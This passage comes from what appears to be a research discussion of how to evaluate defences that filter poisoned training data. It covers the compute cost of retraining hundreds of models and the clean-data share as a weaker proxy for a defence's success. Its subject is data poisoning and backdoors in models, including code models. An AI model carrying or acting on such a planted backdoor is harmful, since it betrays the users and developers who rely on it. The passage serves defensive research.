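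The protocol would take a lot of computing time. Testing one detector on one dataset, with six families of three attacks each, three poisoning rates and ten repetitions, would require 540 retrained models, not counting the comparisons. Abad and colleagues' experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, and nobody could retrain a large language model from scratch hundreds of times.

Researchers could do less retraining by using what share of each filtered dataset is clean to decide which datasets are worth retraining on. In the tests on code, this share had a correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success. Among tests with the same poisoning rate (5% or 10%), the correlation was only about 0.57, so measuring the share can't replace retraining.
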